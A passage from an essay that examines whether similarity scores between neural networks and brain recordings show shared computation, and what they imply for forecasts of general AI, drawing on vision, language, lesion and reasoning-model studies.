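Neither result has held up well. Leutenegger found a software fault behind the second paper's main finding, that some training methods preserved the match better than others. Then, in November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced the untrained network's advantage to a choice in how to prepare the recordings.

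Each voxel has a typical level of response to pictures. If researchers leave that level in, the patterns for all images look much alike, and the remaining differences mostly reflect how strongly each image drives V1, which depends largely on the image's contrast. The untrained network's activations also differ mainly in overall strength, so the two tables of dissimilarities correlate for a reason that has little to do with what is in the pictures. In data from eight people, the untrained network scored 0.116 higher than the trained one when Leutenegger used the raw recordings, but the trained network scored 0.012 higher with the dataset's standard preparation.

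Other choices mattered as well. Across 28 ways of running the analysis on the original three-person dataset, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive. A regression avoids this particular problem because it fits a separate constant for each voxel. With regression, the trained network won in all eight people. These were the average correlations with V1 when each network's features came from a four-by-four grid laid over the image:

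| Model | Numbers per image | Correlation with V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast only | 32 | 0.417 |
| Trained network | 512 | 0.395 |
| Untrained network | 512 | 0.342 |

Learning to recognise objects therefore added 0.053 to the score, and a simple record of where an image is bright and where it has contrast scored higher than both networks. A network can get most of the available V1 score without any ability to see. These networks were very small and trained on tiny images, but Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) report a similar result for AlexNet and 102 neurons in monkey V1 in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*. Training on ImageNet raised the score only modestly, and hand-designed filters did substantially better than any of the learned models.

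Training matters more further along the visual pathway. In an object-selective region, brightness and contrast did worse than both of Leutenegger's networks. The 57% gain that Storrs and colleagues measured was in IT. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) found that architecture alone produced some similarity to the brain, but that early layers matched early visual areas, and late layers matched later ones, only after the network had been trained to categorise objects.

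### The same prediction from different parts

Regression makes ties more likely because it can combine very different features into the same prediction. Suppose a voxel responds with 10 to a clip of a running dog and with 2 to a clip of a parked car. Two models describe these clips, and a third clip of a dog in a car, with three numbers each:

| Model and feature | Dog | Car | Dog in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
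| Object model: fur | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Object model: legs | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Object model: wheels | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Motion model: nearby surfaces | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Motion model: movement | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Motion model: flat ground | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A regression fitted on the first two clips has to find weights that give 10 and 2. For the object model, 2.5 × fur + 0.5 × wheels works, and so does 5 × legs + 0.5 × wheels. For the motion model, 2 × movement is enough. Now apply each formula to the third clip:

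2.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

2 × 3 = 6

All three predict 6 for the third clip. If the voxel responds with about 6, both models get the top score, and nobody can tell from that score whether the voxel responds to fur, legs or movement. The predictions agree because both models place the third clip exactly halfway between the first two, so any weights that fit those two clips give a value halfway between 10 and 2.

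Real regressions work the same way on a larger scale. Höfling and colleagues described each clip with 5,919 numbers and fitted the weights on 1,000 clips. With about six times as many numbers as clips, infinitely many sets of weights can reproduce the measured responses exactly, and ridge regression penalises large weights. Its prediction for a new clip is a weighted sum of the responses to the 1,000 old clips. The model affects that sum only through how similar its numbers are for different clips. Two models that produce the same similarities between clips therefore make the same predictions, even if they have no features in common.

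Testing on new clips limits this flexibility, because it exposes a regression that has only memorised the old ones. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018), an early study of V2, reported an almost perfect fit when the regression could draw on any number of units, attributed it to overfitting, and relied on held-out data for its main results. Features of pure noise would also fit the old clips perfectly, but they would fail on the new ones. To score well, a model has to group the stimuli roughly as the brain does, which is a real achievement but a much smaller one than computing what the brain computes.

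Yerxa and colleagues made the regression less flexible by reducing the number of model units it could use for each neuron, from 1,000 down to five. One network might predict a neuron through a single unit that behaves just like it, while another needs a mixture of 1,000 units to predict it equally well. The two networks score the same when the regression can use 1,000 units, but the first scores much higher when the limit is five.

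The trained networks generally outscored the untrained one by more when the regression used few units. In V1, the untrained AlexNet came close to the trained version only when the regression could combine hundreds of units. In V2, the models differed mainly in how much their few best units could predict, and adding more units helped all of them by similar amounts. Part of an untrained network's usual score therefore comes from the number of units available to the regression.

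### A loose measure or a shared solution?

One reason for the ties is that the measure is too loose to detect differences between good models. The other possible reason is that the models really have become alike. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that capable models come to represent the world in the same way, even when their designs and training data differ, because they are all modelling the same reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If brains also come to represent the world this way, a good model of the world will resemble a brain even if nobody designed it to.

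According to a related argument, the contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions. Many programs could tell day from night, but far fewer could name a thousand kinds of object, so systems that can do the harder task should have more in common with each other.

The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | If the measure is too loose | If good models converge |
|---|---|---|
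| Compare the models with one another | They may differ a great deal | They share most of what predicts the brain |
| Allow the regression fewer units | Ties between good models break | Ties mostly survive |
| Compare patterns across regions | Tied models diverge | Tied models agree with the brain |
| Try more capable models | No steady trend | The fit keeps improving |

Convergence does well on the first test. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions (directions of variation in a network's activity) from networks with different designs, tasks and training images. The dimensions that recurred across networks matched human fMRI data best, and keeping fewer than ten of them per network hardly changed the network's representational similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision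 Models* (2026) found the same tendency in 162 models and recordings from monkey IT. The more a model's dimensions recurred in other models, the better it predicted the neurons' responses (a correlation of 0.74).

These findings are hard to explain if the regression alone produces the match. But they also show that the match depends on only a few of a network's dimensions. A network needs far more than ten dimensions to sort photographs into 1,000 categories or reconstruct a room in 3D, yet the dimensions beyond those ten barely affect its score.

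The models' similar scores may also partly reflect how similarity is measured. *Representation Biases* (2026) argues that networks represent some features much more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to their importance, such as being simple or common in the training data. Representational similarity analysis gives most weight to whatever varies most. If networks and brains both represent simple, common features most strongly, they will score as similar even if they differ in the weaker features that much of their computation depends on.

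The other three tests mostly count against full convergence. Limiting the units separates trained networks from untrained ones, but this is only weak evidence about good models, because Yerxa and colleagues compared just a few and all the networks among them were versions of AlexNet. The pattern test gives a clearer result because it broke ties between some of the best available models, and none of them reached the brain's standard. In the capability test, the fit to monkey IT stops rising or declines among the most accurate image networks. Höfling and colleagues take that as a sign that further gains in performance come from solutions that aren't necessarily the brain's.

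Some results fit either explanation. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues) reports that language models, which learn from text alone, accurately predict visual responses in both people and monkeys. Convergence would explain this, since text and images describe the same world. A sceptic would point out that monkeys have no language, so a language model must be predicting their responses from something very general, such as which scenes contain animals.

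Other teams have obtained good fits that convergence can't easily explain. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) describes networks that started from random weights and learned only to predict one region's fMRI responses. They rivalled networks trained on visual tasks. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (2023) found that a network could predict visual areas accurately without building later areas' features out of earlier ones. It also notes that networks without feedback connections predict the visual cortex as well as networks with them, even though the cortex has many such connections.

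A limited form of convergence best fits these findings, close to what Höfling and colleagues suggest. Natural scenes have strong regularities, and brains and networks both adapt to them, so they develop a common set of general-purpose features. Standard scores mostly reflect those features. Beyond them, systems can solve the same task in different ways, and the usual measures are not strict enough to detect the differences.

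A more direct test would be to find images on which two tied models make opposite predictions and record how the brain responds to them. Most datasets use a general selection of photographs or videos, on which good models tend to agree, so they are poorly suited to telling tied models apart.

### What each explanation would mean for a forecast

If very different models score about equally well because the measure is too loose to separate them, a forecaster learns very little when another model matches a brain region. The score can't show which of the models, if any, works the way the region does.

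Full convergence would make the scores more useful. It would support Jacob Cannell's view that human intelligence doesn't depend on a special piece of brain design, because ordinary training would keep producing the brain's solutions. But a forecaster could count that evidence only once for each kind of ability, because a tenth network converging on the same features as the first nine wouldn't bring general AI any closer. In the nine-network comparison, AlexNet, from 2012, matched IT as well as networks that made a quarter as many errors, so most of this evidence about vision is more than a decade old.

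A forecaster can't infer from a low similarity score that a network lacks some ability it still needs. That inference would hold if all capable systems had to converge on something like the brain, but some of the most accurate vision networks fit inferior temporal (IT) cortex no better than much weaker ones.

Under limited convergence, a match with the brain is evidence that a network has learned the regularities of ordinary scenes. This was a real advance when networks first did it. That success gives some reason to expect that training on other kinds of data will also produce useful general features without anyone copying the brain, but it doesn't show how much more a system needs to reason or plan with those features.

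## Does a good fit show that a model computes what the brain region computes?

Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes argued about this in the comments on Byrnes's post about how much computing power general AI would need. Cannell, who had used brain matches to support his forecast, wrote that language models and the brain's language areas perform mostly the same computations, though the brain carries them out in a completely different way on very different hardware. He argued that "the task itself determines the solution", so two systems that both learn to predict language well will end up computing much the same thing. He cited three brain studies as evidence, including the 2021 study behind the "nearly 100%" figure.

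Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. Suppose the visual cortex is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, but scientists have never thought of convolution and know only fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They compare a fully connected network with the cortex, find similar features in similar layers, and announce that the cortex is a fully connected network. The two would still differ in some puzzling ways, such as the cortex learning from fewer examples and probably handling strange images differently. But many experiments would miss these differences, and only researchers who studied the brain's wiring or ran more sophisticated tests would know the announcement was wrong.

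A defender of Cannell could answer that these scientists are nearly right. A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, so a fully connected network with enough training can come close to the same function. The dispute is then about whether the remaining differences matter. In the same exchange, Cannell estimated that GPT-3 had learned from almost a thousand times as much text as a person's language cortex. He explained the gap by saying that the brain is a much larger network, which can learn more from each example. He may be right, but the scientists in the thought experiment could have explained away their own puzzle in the same way.

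### Information, algorithm and ability

Byrnes looked at one of the studies that Cannell cited and asked whether he had understood it. It seemed to him to show that some brain areas respond to the word "cat" much as parts of a language model do. It did not seem to show that the model is useful for other tasks in the way the brain area is. His question separates claims that "the same computation" runs together:

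| Claim | What it means | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Same information | The model's activity varies with the same features of the stimulus as the brain's | Predict one from the other on new stimuli |
| Same algorithm | The model goes through the same steps to reach its result | Compare the steps and the wiring, and change something to see whether both react alike |
| Same abilities | The model can do the same tasks as well | Give it the tasks |

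Two people can end up with the same information and solve the same problem using different algorithms. To multiply 17 by 23, one person works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, then adds them to get 391. The other notices that the numbers are 20 − 3 and 20 + 3, and works out 20² − 3² = 400 − 9 = 391. The difference shows up when they try 17 × 24, because the second person's shortcut would then require squaring 20.5 instead of a whole number.

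A model can also contain information that predicts a brain region's responses without having the ability that region supports. Conwell and colleagues predicted monkeys' responses to photographs using language models that received only the photographs' captions. These models can't see, and they can't have carried out the steps by which a monkey's visual system turns light into a response.

### Simulations with a known answer

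Nobody knows the brain's algorithm, so researchers can't directly check whether the model with the best score uses it. They can test the scoring method by comparing models with an artificial network instead of a brain.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) did this in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They used six network designs: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network (one with feedback connections), a transformer, and a "mixer" built from fully connected operations on image patches. One network stood in for the brain. The candidate models were the other five designs and a second copy of the stand-in, usually trained from different random starting weights. The researchers then ran the usual regression on 3,200 of the images that Brain-Score uses.

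The researchers made the test much easier than one using real brain recordings. Their simulated recordings contained no noise, the right design was among the candidates, and they sampled 3,000 units per layer. They estimate that matching the coverage of real electrode recordings would mean sampling between 1 and 200 units per layer.

The correct design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers in three of the six networks. When ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, stood in for the brain, the recurrent network sometimes scored higher. A neuroscientist with that result would have wrongly concluded that the brain had feedback connections.

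In a second test, the researchers left the exact design out of the candidates, as in Byrnes's thought experiment, and asked only whether the scores would identify the right family. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The two families' scores overlapped heavily in almost all layers, and the regression showed no significant difference between them in ten layers.

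Han and colleagues also noticed that AlexNet predicts responses in a monkey's visual cortex about as well as it predicts those of another copy of AlexNet. The cortex is unlikely to resemble AlexNet as closely as another copy does, so the regression probably misses much of what the two copies share. A score at this level is therefore weak evidence of how close the match is.

The scores identified the right network better with realistic images than with textures or noise. When the researchers used a different measure, centred kernel alignment, and recorded every unit, the right design scored clearly higher than the others. Better recordings should therefore make the scores more informative.

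### How often the best-fitting model is the right one

Avitan and Golan (2025) added realistic noise in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They simulated people's judgements instead of brain activity, using a task in which a person sees three photographs and picks the odd one out. A model makes this choice by calculating how similar it finds each pair. For photographs a, b and c, the probability that it picks a is:

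P(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

S_bc is the similarity of b and c, and T sets how random the choices are. If S_bc is 2, the other similarities are 0, and T is 1, the model picks a about 79% of the time.

Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision models so that the model matched 4.5 million human judgements as closely as possible. In each simulation, one model generated artificial judgements, which were calibrated to be as variable as people's. They then refitted the transformations of all 20 models to those judgements and checked which model best predicted new ones. They ran 600 simulations for each dataset size.

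With a few thousand judgements, the right model came first in fewer than 20% of simulations, compared with 5% by guessing. With 100,000 judgements, which is typical of a small experiment, it came first in fewer than half, and with 4.2 million, in fewer than 80%. When the researchers added ten more models, the success rate levelled off near 70%. Even distinguishing convolutional networks from transformers worked only about 70% of the time.

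More data couldn't fix this because the errors were systematic. For example, one version of CLIP often scored highest when another model had generated the data. Refitting changes each model's pattern of similarities, and the models that changed most were the hardest to identify afterwards. When Avitan and Golan allowed less refitting, they identified the right model more often, but all the models predicted human judgements less well.

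These percentages don't carry over to brain recordings, which differ greatly from single choices among three pictures. But the brain is a harder case in one respect, because the true model is never among the models being compared.

### The right predictions from the wrong wiring

The clearest example of a model that predicts well but has the wrong mechanism comes from a simulated zebrafish. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) studies a simulated larva that turns and swims to follow moving stripes. The researchers know exactly how the 36 units in its circuit are connected. An AI system wrote hundreds of programs to predict the units' activity, keeping and improving the most accurate ones.

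The best program beat standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten on the kinds of motion it had been fitted to, but its accuracy fell sharply on a new kind of motion. Its wiring was also wrong. In the real circuit, one group of neurons gets its signal from an earlier visual stage. In the program, that stage had mostly no effect on those neurons, and they drove one another instead.

The researchers then repeated the search and told the AI system which connections existed, but not how strong they were or whether they excited or inhibited. The best new program worked out both, reduced the wiring error more than thirtyfold and did much better on the new motion. This supports Byrnes's point that studying the brain's structure can expose a mistake that prediction scores miss. It also shows that testing on new stimuli helps only if they are of a new kind, since both programs had done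 well on new recordings of familiar motion.

### Predicting the model from the brain

The usual regression ignores any features in a network that have no counterpart in the brain. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2026) introduced a test for these features that uses neurons in monkey IT to predict each unit in a network.

According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the monkeys saw 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, plus 300 outlines, drawings and other variations. The networks explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' units. Prediction between two monkeys' neurons worked equally well in both directions.

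The comparison between monkeys matters because electrodes record only a tiny sample of IT. If the sample were too small to predict anything well, it should have failed for the other monkey too. The model units that the neurons could predict were also better at predicting human behaviour, so the remaining units seem less relevant to how people recognise objects. Kar concludes that networks solve visual tasks partly with "internal strategies that the brain may not use".

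But a low reverse score doesn't prove that the algorithms differ, because it also depends on how a network spreads its activity over its features. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) showed this in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained an image network in the ordinary way, with an extra penalty that concentrated its activity in fewer dimensions. The variance that monkey neurons could explain in the network's units rose from 12% to 29%. They combined the two directions in one score:

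combined score = 2 × F × R / (F + R)

F is the share of variance explained from network to brain, and R is the share explained from brain to network. The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. With R at 29%, F must have been about 33%, so F and R had moved closer together partly because the network predicted the brain less well. The training used no brain data. A network can therefore improve on this test by dropping features that the brain lacks, without gaining any new information about how the brain works.

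Some regions of the human brain respond selectively to faces, bodies or places, and many networks contain units that do the same. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* removed such units to test whether the regression needed them, and reports that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the matching brain regions. A network can therefore score well on the brain's face region even if its own face units contribute nothing to the prediction.

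### Letting real brains set the standard

All of these results depend on how freely a researcher may map one system onto the other. Regression may be too permissive, but requiring each unit to match one neuron would be too strict. Even two human brains would fail that test, because people can differ by up to a factor of two in the number of neurons in the neocortex.

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025) proposes a way to choose the mapping between a model and a brain. The method is to find the strictest kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then use that kind of mapping between the model and the brain in both directions. By this standard, a good model and an animal's brain should predict each other's responses as well as the brains of two animals of the same species do.

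They first tried this on copies of AlexNet trained from different random weights. A linear regression predicted the units' weighted sums in one copy from those in another very well. In the middle layers, it predicted the units' outputs, which are a nonlinear function of those sums, only moderately well. The copies are very similar, but the function makes the relationship between their outputs nonlinear, which a linear regression can't capture. This helps to explain why one copy of AlexNet predicts another no better than it predicts the brain. The researchers got much better predictions by undoing the function, fitting the regression and applying the function again.

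An approximate version of the same correction improved predictions between real mice, using recordings from 31 animals. It made no difference in human fMRI data, perhaps because each voxel averages over so many neurons. Ordinary ridge regression did best on the human data.

Thobani and colleagues also measured how well each mapping tells brain areas apart:

specificity = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average difference between the same area in different subjects, and b is the average difference between that area and other areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, specificity is 0.6. The mappings that predicted best also tended to have the highest specificity, so the researchers conclude that accurate prediction need not conflict with identifying the right mechanism.

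This is compatible with Avitan and Golan's findings because the two teams measured different things. Telling V1 from V4 is easier than telling which of 20 well-trained networks produced a set of data, and a mapping could do the first reliably and still fail at the second. Both teams agree that the standard one-way regression distinguishes poorly between models. Thobani and colleagues found that several networks scored about the same when used to predict human brain activity, but their scores differed greatly when brain activity was used to predict the networks. The best match was a network whose training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex do.

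### A stricter standard for language models

Most of this work concerns vision, while Cannell's claim is about language. Jia (2026) tested six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* The brain data came from people listening to speech or watching films. To count as aligned, a model had to pass four tests:

- It had to predict brain activity better than simple properties of the text and better than the strongest of several decoys, such as the model's own features shifted in time or computed from shuffled words.
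- Its pattern of matches across brain sites had to resemble a real brain's, much as in the cross-region test that broke ties between vision models.
- Removing one kind of information from it, such as how surprising each word is, had to damage the predictions that should depend on that information more than the others.
- Its score had to come close enough to the score between brains.

None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four tests. Looser standards would have produced many successes. For example, in 196 of the 414 prediction comparisons, the model beat the simple text properties, but a decoy did at least as well as the model.

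Jia's title says that prediction scores are not enough, and the tests do show that a decoy can easily imitate a success. The tests are weaker evidence about models that fit well, because few of the tested models did. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a correlation above zero before any controls. The tests may also be too strict for some of the data. When Jia put one person's brain activity in the model's place, that activity passed the pattern test in one dataset and failed it in another. A language model's failure in the second dataset is therefore very weak evidence about the model.

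*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024) tested what information the model and the brain share by giving a language model altered versions of sentences and using the results to predict people's brain responses to the originals. The meanings of the words contributed more to the match than the grammar did. If that is right, the match is weak evidence for a shared algorithm, since working out how words combine is a large part of understanding a sentence. But the study held out single sentences, so the leak between neighbouring sentences may have affected its results.

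### The case for experiments that change something

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers et al., 2022) argues that networks may predict brain responses well while having little in common with biological vision. Its main objection is to the evidence from benchmarks, which score a model on how well it predicts responses to a large collection of images in which many properties vary together. Psychologists instead change one property at a time, such as an object's shape or texture, to find out which one people rely on. Bowers et al. say that networks explain almost none of the results from such experiments. Byrnes pointed Cannell to this paper when he wanted a sceptical source on language models and brains.

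*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the general principle that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of exposing the claim's flaws. The simulations suggest that one-way regression has some chance of exposing a wrong algorithm, but often not a large one.

Modellers who replied to Bowers et al. agreed that prediction isn't sufficient, but they regarded it as a necessary first step, since a model that can't predict a region's responses can't be a correct account of them. Some also argued that there is no need to choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments, because the same model can be tested with both. Controlled experiments answer specific questions, and benchmarks test whether a model copes with the variety of natural images. In their response to the commentaries, Bowers et al. reported wide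 agreement that psychology should help to build better models and that networks will have an important role. The two sides still disagreed about what models are for and how to judge a match.

Modellers have also run the kind of experiment their critics ask for. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks* describes one in which Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images for particular sites in monkey V4. These images made the sites fire 39% faster than their maximum for natural images. A model that had only learned coincidences in ordinary photographs would be unlikely to achieve this, so the result is good evidence that the network had captured what those sites respond to. It is weaker evidence about how the brain gets from image to response, because the experimenters changed the images and not the brain's processing.

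Other researchers have compared how brains and networks learn. MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* reports a July 2026 study in which monkeys and a network with a brain-like design learned to identify the same objects. As the network improved, it reorganised much as the monkeys' brains did. Meta's *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) examined backpropagation, the standard training method, which works out how each weight should change by passing errors backwards through the network. The network's activations lined up with the stages of the visual system, but the backward signals did not. So a brain and a network may change in similar ways because they are learning the same task, even if they learn it differently.

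The fit also depends on the animal's task. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with the IT neurons of two monkeys, which saw the same 1,320 images while watching passively and while picking out objects. The networks fit worse during the task, although the researchers had expected a better fit because the networks are built to recognise objects. This suggests that scores from passive viewing miss some of what IT contributes.

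### Which claim a forecast needs

General AI is defined by what a system can do, so a forecast needs a claim about abilities. Similarity scores give direct evidence only about the information a model and the brain share. To get from shared information to abilities, forecasters usually argue that a model that matches the brain's activity must work as the brain does, and so must be able to do what the brain does. The simulations show that inferring how a model works from its match to brain activity is unreliable.

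A system can also have an ability without using the brain's algorithm for it. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, a reply to Bowers et al., Linsley and Serre (2023) accept that networks often rival human accuracy by using strategies very different from people's, and add that this difference is growing as networks become more accurate. The difference is a serious failure for a neuroscientist, but it matters less to someone forecasting general AI, because the networks can still recognise objects.

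Cannell's own argument makes the scores less important than they look. If the task determines the solution, any system that performs the task well must have found that solution, so a forecaster can test performance instead of measuring similarity. If the task allows several solutions, a high similarity score doesn't show which one the system has found.

Knowing the algorithm would still help predict abilities that nobody has tested yet. Two systems with the same algorithm should succeed and fail on the same new problems, while two systems that have only given the same answers so far may not. For example, if language models had the brain's algorithm for learning language as well as for processing it, forecasters could expect them to learn from about as little text as a child does. Cannell estimates that GPT-3 needed almost a thousand times more.

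## Have the brain regions that general intelligence depends on been tested?

The brain regions that general intelligence depends on have mostly not been tested. Researchers have compared AI models mainly with the visual pathway and the language network, using recordings of people or monkeys who were looking, listening or reading. Brain imaging and studies of brain damage link the ability to solve unfamiliar problems to other areas, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes. Some models now also predict activity in those areas, but nearly always in people watching films.

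### What the recordings cover

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a Meta model that predicts fMRI responses across the brain. The model uses one of the largest collections of recordings, which combines eight datasets and totals 1,118 hours of scans from 720 people. Participants watched films or short videos for about 705 of those hours and listened to speech, mostly stories, for about 413. The researchers acknowledge that their model treats the brain as "a passive observer" and leaves out how it produces behaviour.

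The Algonauts 2025 challenge, a public contest in predicting brain activity, used part of the same material. Four people each watched about 80 hours of the sitcom *Friends* and several films. These two projects cover far more of the brain than the earlier studies, but the participants did much the same things:

| Recordings | Subjects | Regions scored | What the subjects did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrimpf and colleagues, 2018 | 2 macaques | V4 and IT | Looked at pictures |
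| Schrimpf and colleagues, 2021 | 5 to 10 people per experiment | Language network | Read sentences or listened to stories |
| Höfling and colleagues, 2026 | 10 people | 19 visual regions | Watched three-second videos |
| Algonauts 2025 | 4 people | Whole cortex | Watched a sitcom and films |
| TRIBE v2 | 720 people | Whole cortex and some deeper structures | Watched films and videos or listened to speech |

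The quality of the data also varies by brain region. Most electrode recordings come from the visual areas of monkeys. Monkeys can't replace people in studies of language, so most of the evidence about language and reasoning comes from fMRI.

Even in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex, image networks fit the neurons worse when the animals had a task to do. The fit could drop at least as much in a frontal area, because activity there depends heavily on what a person is trying to do.

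### Reasoning without language

A model's similarity to the language network would be much stronger evidence about the distance to general AI if people used that network to reason. In July 2026, Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT published a study that tested whether they do. The group scanned healthy adults as they worked on logic problems, and also gave logic problems to people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. These patients had extensive damage to their language areas. *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026) reports that people can do well on tasks that require logical reasoning even when their language is severely impaired.

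The scans were consistent with this. In one task, participants had to work out a hidden rule that turned one list into another by testing their guesses on new lists. In a control condition, the researchers told them the rule and they only had to apply it. The language network's response stayed close to baseline while participants searched for the rule. The multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become more active in many kinds of hard tasks, responded strongly, and more so when participants had to find the rule than when they only applied it.

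The two methods support each other. Hope Kean, who led the experiments, explained to PsyPost in *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* that imaging shows whether the language areas take part in reasoning, while the aphasia cases show whether a person needs an intact language system to reason.

The multiple-demand network was active when people inferred rules and when they solved matrix puzzles, in which they complete a visual pattern. But it didn't seem to take part when they judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises, a result that the McGovern Institute, where the group works, describes as surprising. That task engaged a different set of frontal and parietal regions. So a model that matched both the language network and the multiple-demand network might still not match the regions people use for deduction.

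### Which damage impairs problem-solving

The multiple-demand network includes frontal and parietal areas in both hemispheres, medial prefrontal areas and part of the inferior temporal lobe, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). Imaging can show that these areas are active during a hard task, but to find out whether the task depends on them, researchers need to study patients with brain damage.

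Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues examined 80 such patients in studies published in 2010 and 2018. They measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems rather than use knowledge already learned. The more of the multiple-demand network a patient had lost, the larger the drop in fluid intelligence. Damage to the language areas predicted difficulty in producing words quickly, but not the drop in fluid intelligence.

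Other lesion studies put more weight on the connections between brain areas. Jan Gläscher and colleagues mapped the intelligence scores of 241 patients in 2010 and found that general intelligence depended on frontal and parietal areas and the white matter, the bundles of nerve fibres that link them. *Structural correlates of aphasia severity, cognitive impairment, and outcome after stroke* (Haldin, Lœvenbruck and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes aphasia to disconnected networks. In its patients, damage along the two main language pathways was associated with more severe aphasia and trouble naming things, while damage to executive control networks was associated with problems in executive functions, such as planning and switching between tasks.

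Lesion maps are coarse because strokes follow blood vessels and often destroy neighbouring areas together, so it can be hard to tell which loss caused a problem. But the maps agree with the imaging that fluid intelligence depends heavily on areas outside the language network. If the white matter matters as much as Gläscher and colleagues suggest, similarity scores are also limited because researchers calculate them area by area. A model could match each area without combining information as the connected areas do.

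### What a match with the language network leaves open

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied the separation of language and thought to AI in 2024. They drew the distinction between formal and functional competence that AlKhamissi and colleagues later used to sort benchmarks. In people, formal competence depends on the language network, while functional competence also needs other systems, including the multiple-demand network. Mahowald and colleagues argued that learning to predict words could give a model excellent grammar without reliable reasoning, and that fluent text is therefore a poor guide to how well a model thinks.

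On this view, even a perfect match with the language network would show only that a model has reproduced a system that people can lose most of and still reason. Results from the Pythia models fit this view. Their brain scores rose until the models had learned grammar, then stayed flat while their reasoning improved.

A model scored on how well it predicts the brain's language network may still be able to reason, whatever its score. An artificial network needn't divide its work as the brain does, and may handle grammar and arithmetic in the same layers. Its score would be the same however much reasoning ability it had in features that don't help to predict the language network.

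Another objection is that a child might need language to learn how to reason, even though an adult can reason without it, as the patients with aphasia show. Those patients had used language for decades before their injuries. Similarly, an AI model that learns to predict people's written reasoning may pick up some of the reasoning too. Developers also build reasoning models by training language models further, so mastering language has been a useful starting point. I find this the better objection because it gives a reason why progress on language might bring general AI closer. But it is a reason to care about language ability, which anyone can test directly, and the brain score adds little to those tests.

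### Reasoning models and human effort

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers train them by rewarding correct answers. If this training makes a model work more like the multiple-demand network, the similarity should appear in comparisons with people solving problems. Most of these comparisons so far use behaviour instead of brain activity.

Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning with how long people spent on the same problems, across seven kinds of reasoning task. The model wrote more on both the individual problems and the kinds of task that took people longer, and five other reasoning models gave similar results.

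*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) repeated the comparison with a task meant to rule out a shortcut. In formal logic, a model could learn which kinds of problem look hard and write more about them without doing any more work. Arthur instead used abduction, choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone had rung during a performance, a question whose form doesn't show how hard it is.

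The study used 160 items and 120 people, each of whom answered 40. Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before correlating the models' token counts with people's response times. The correlation was 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and between 0.23 and 0.41 for six other reasoning models. It was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning training, but the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging many runs of the same model raised the correlation, from 0.41 to 0.55 in the case of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

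People and models also tended to fail on the same items. Participants answered correctly 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning and hadn't simply memorised the answers. Flawed items might also explain the errors. The averages imply that DeepSeek-R1 missed only about 17 of the 160 items, and people did no better than guessing on those, as they would if some were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

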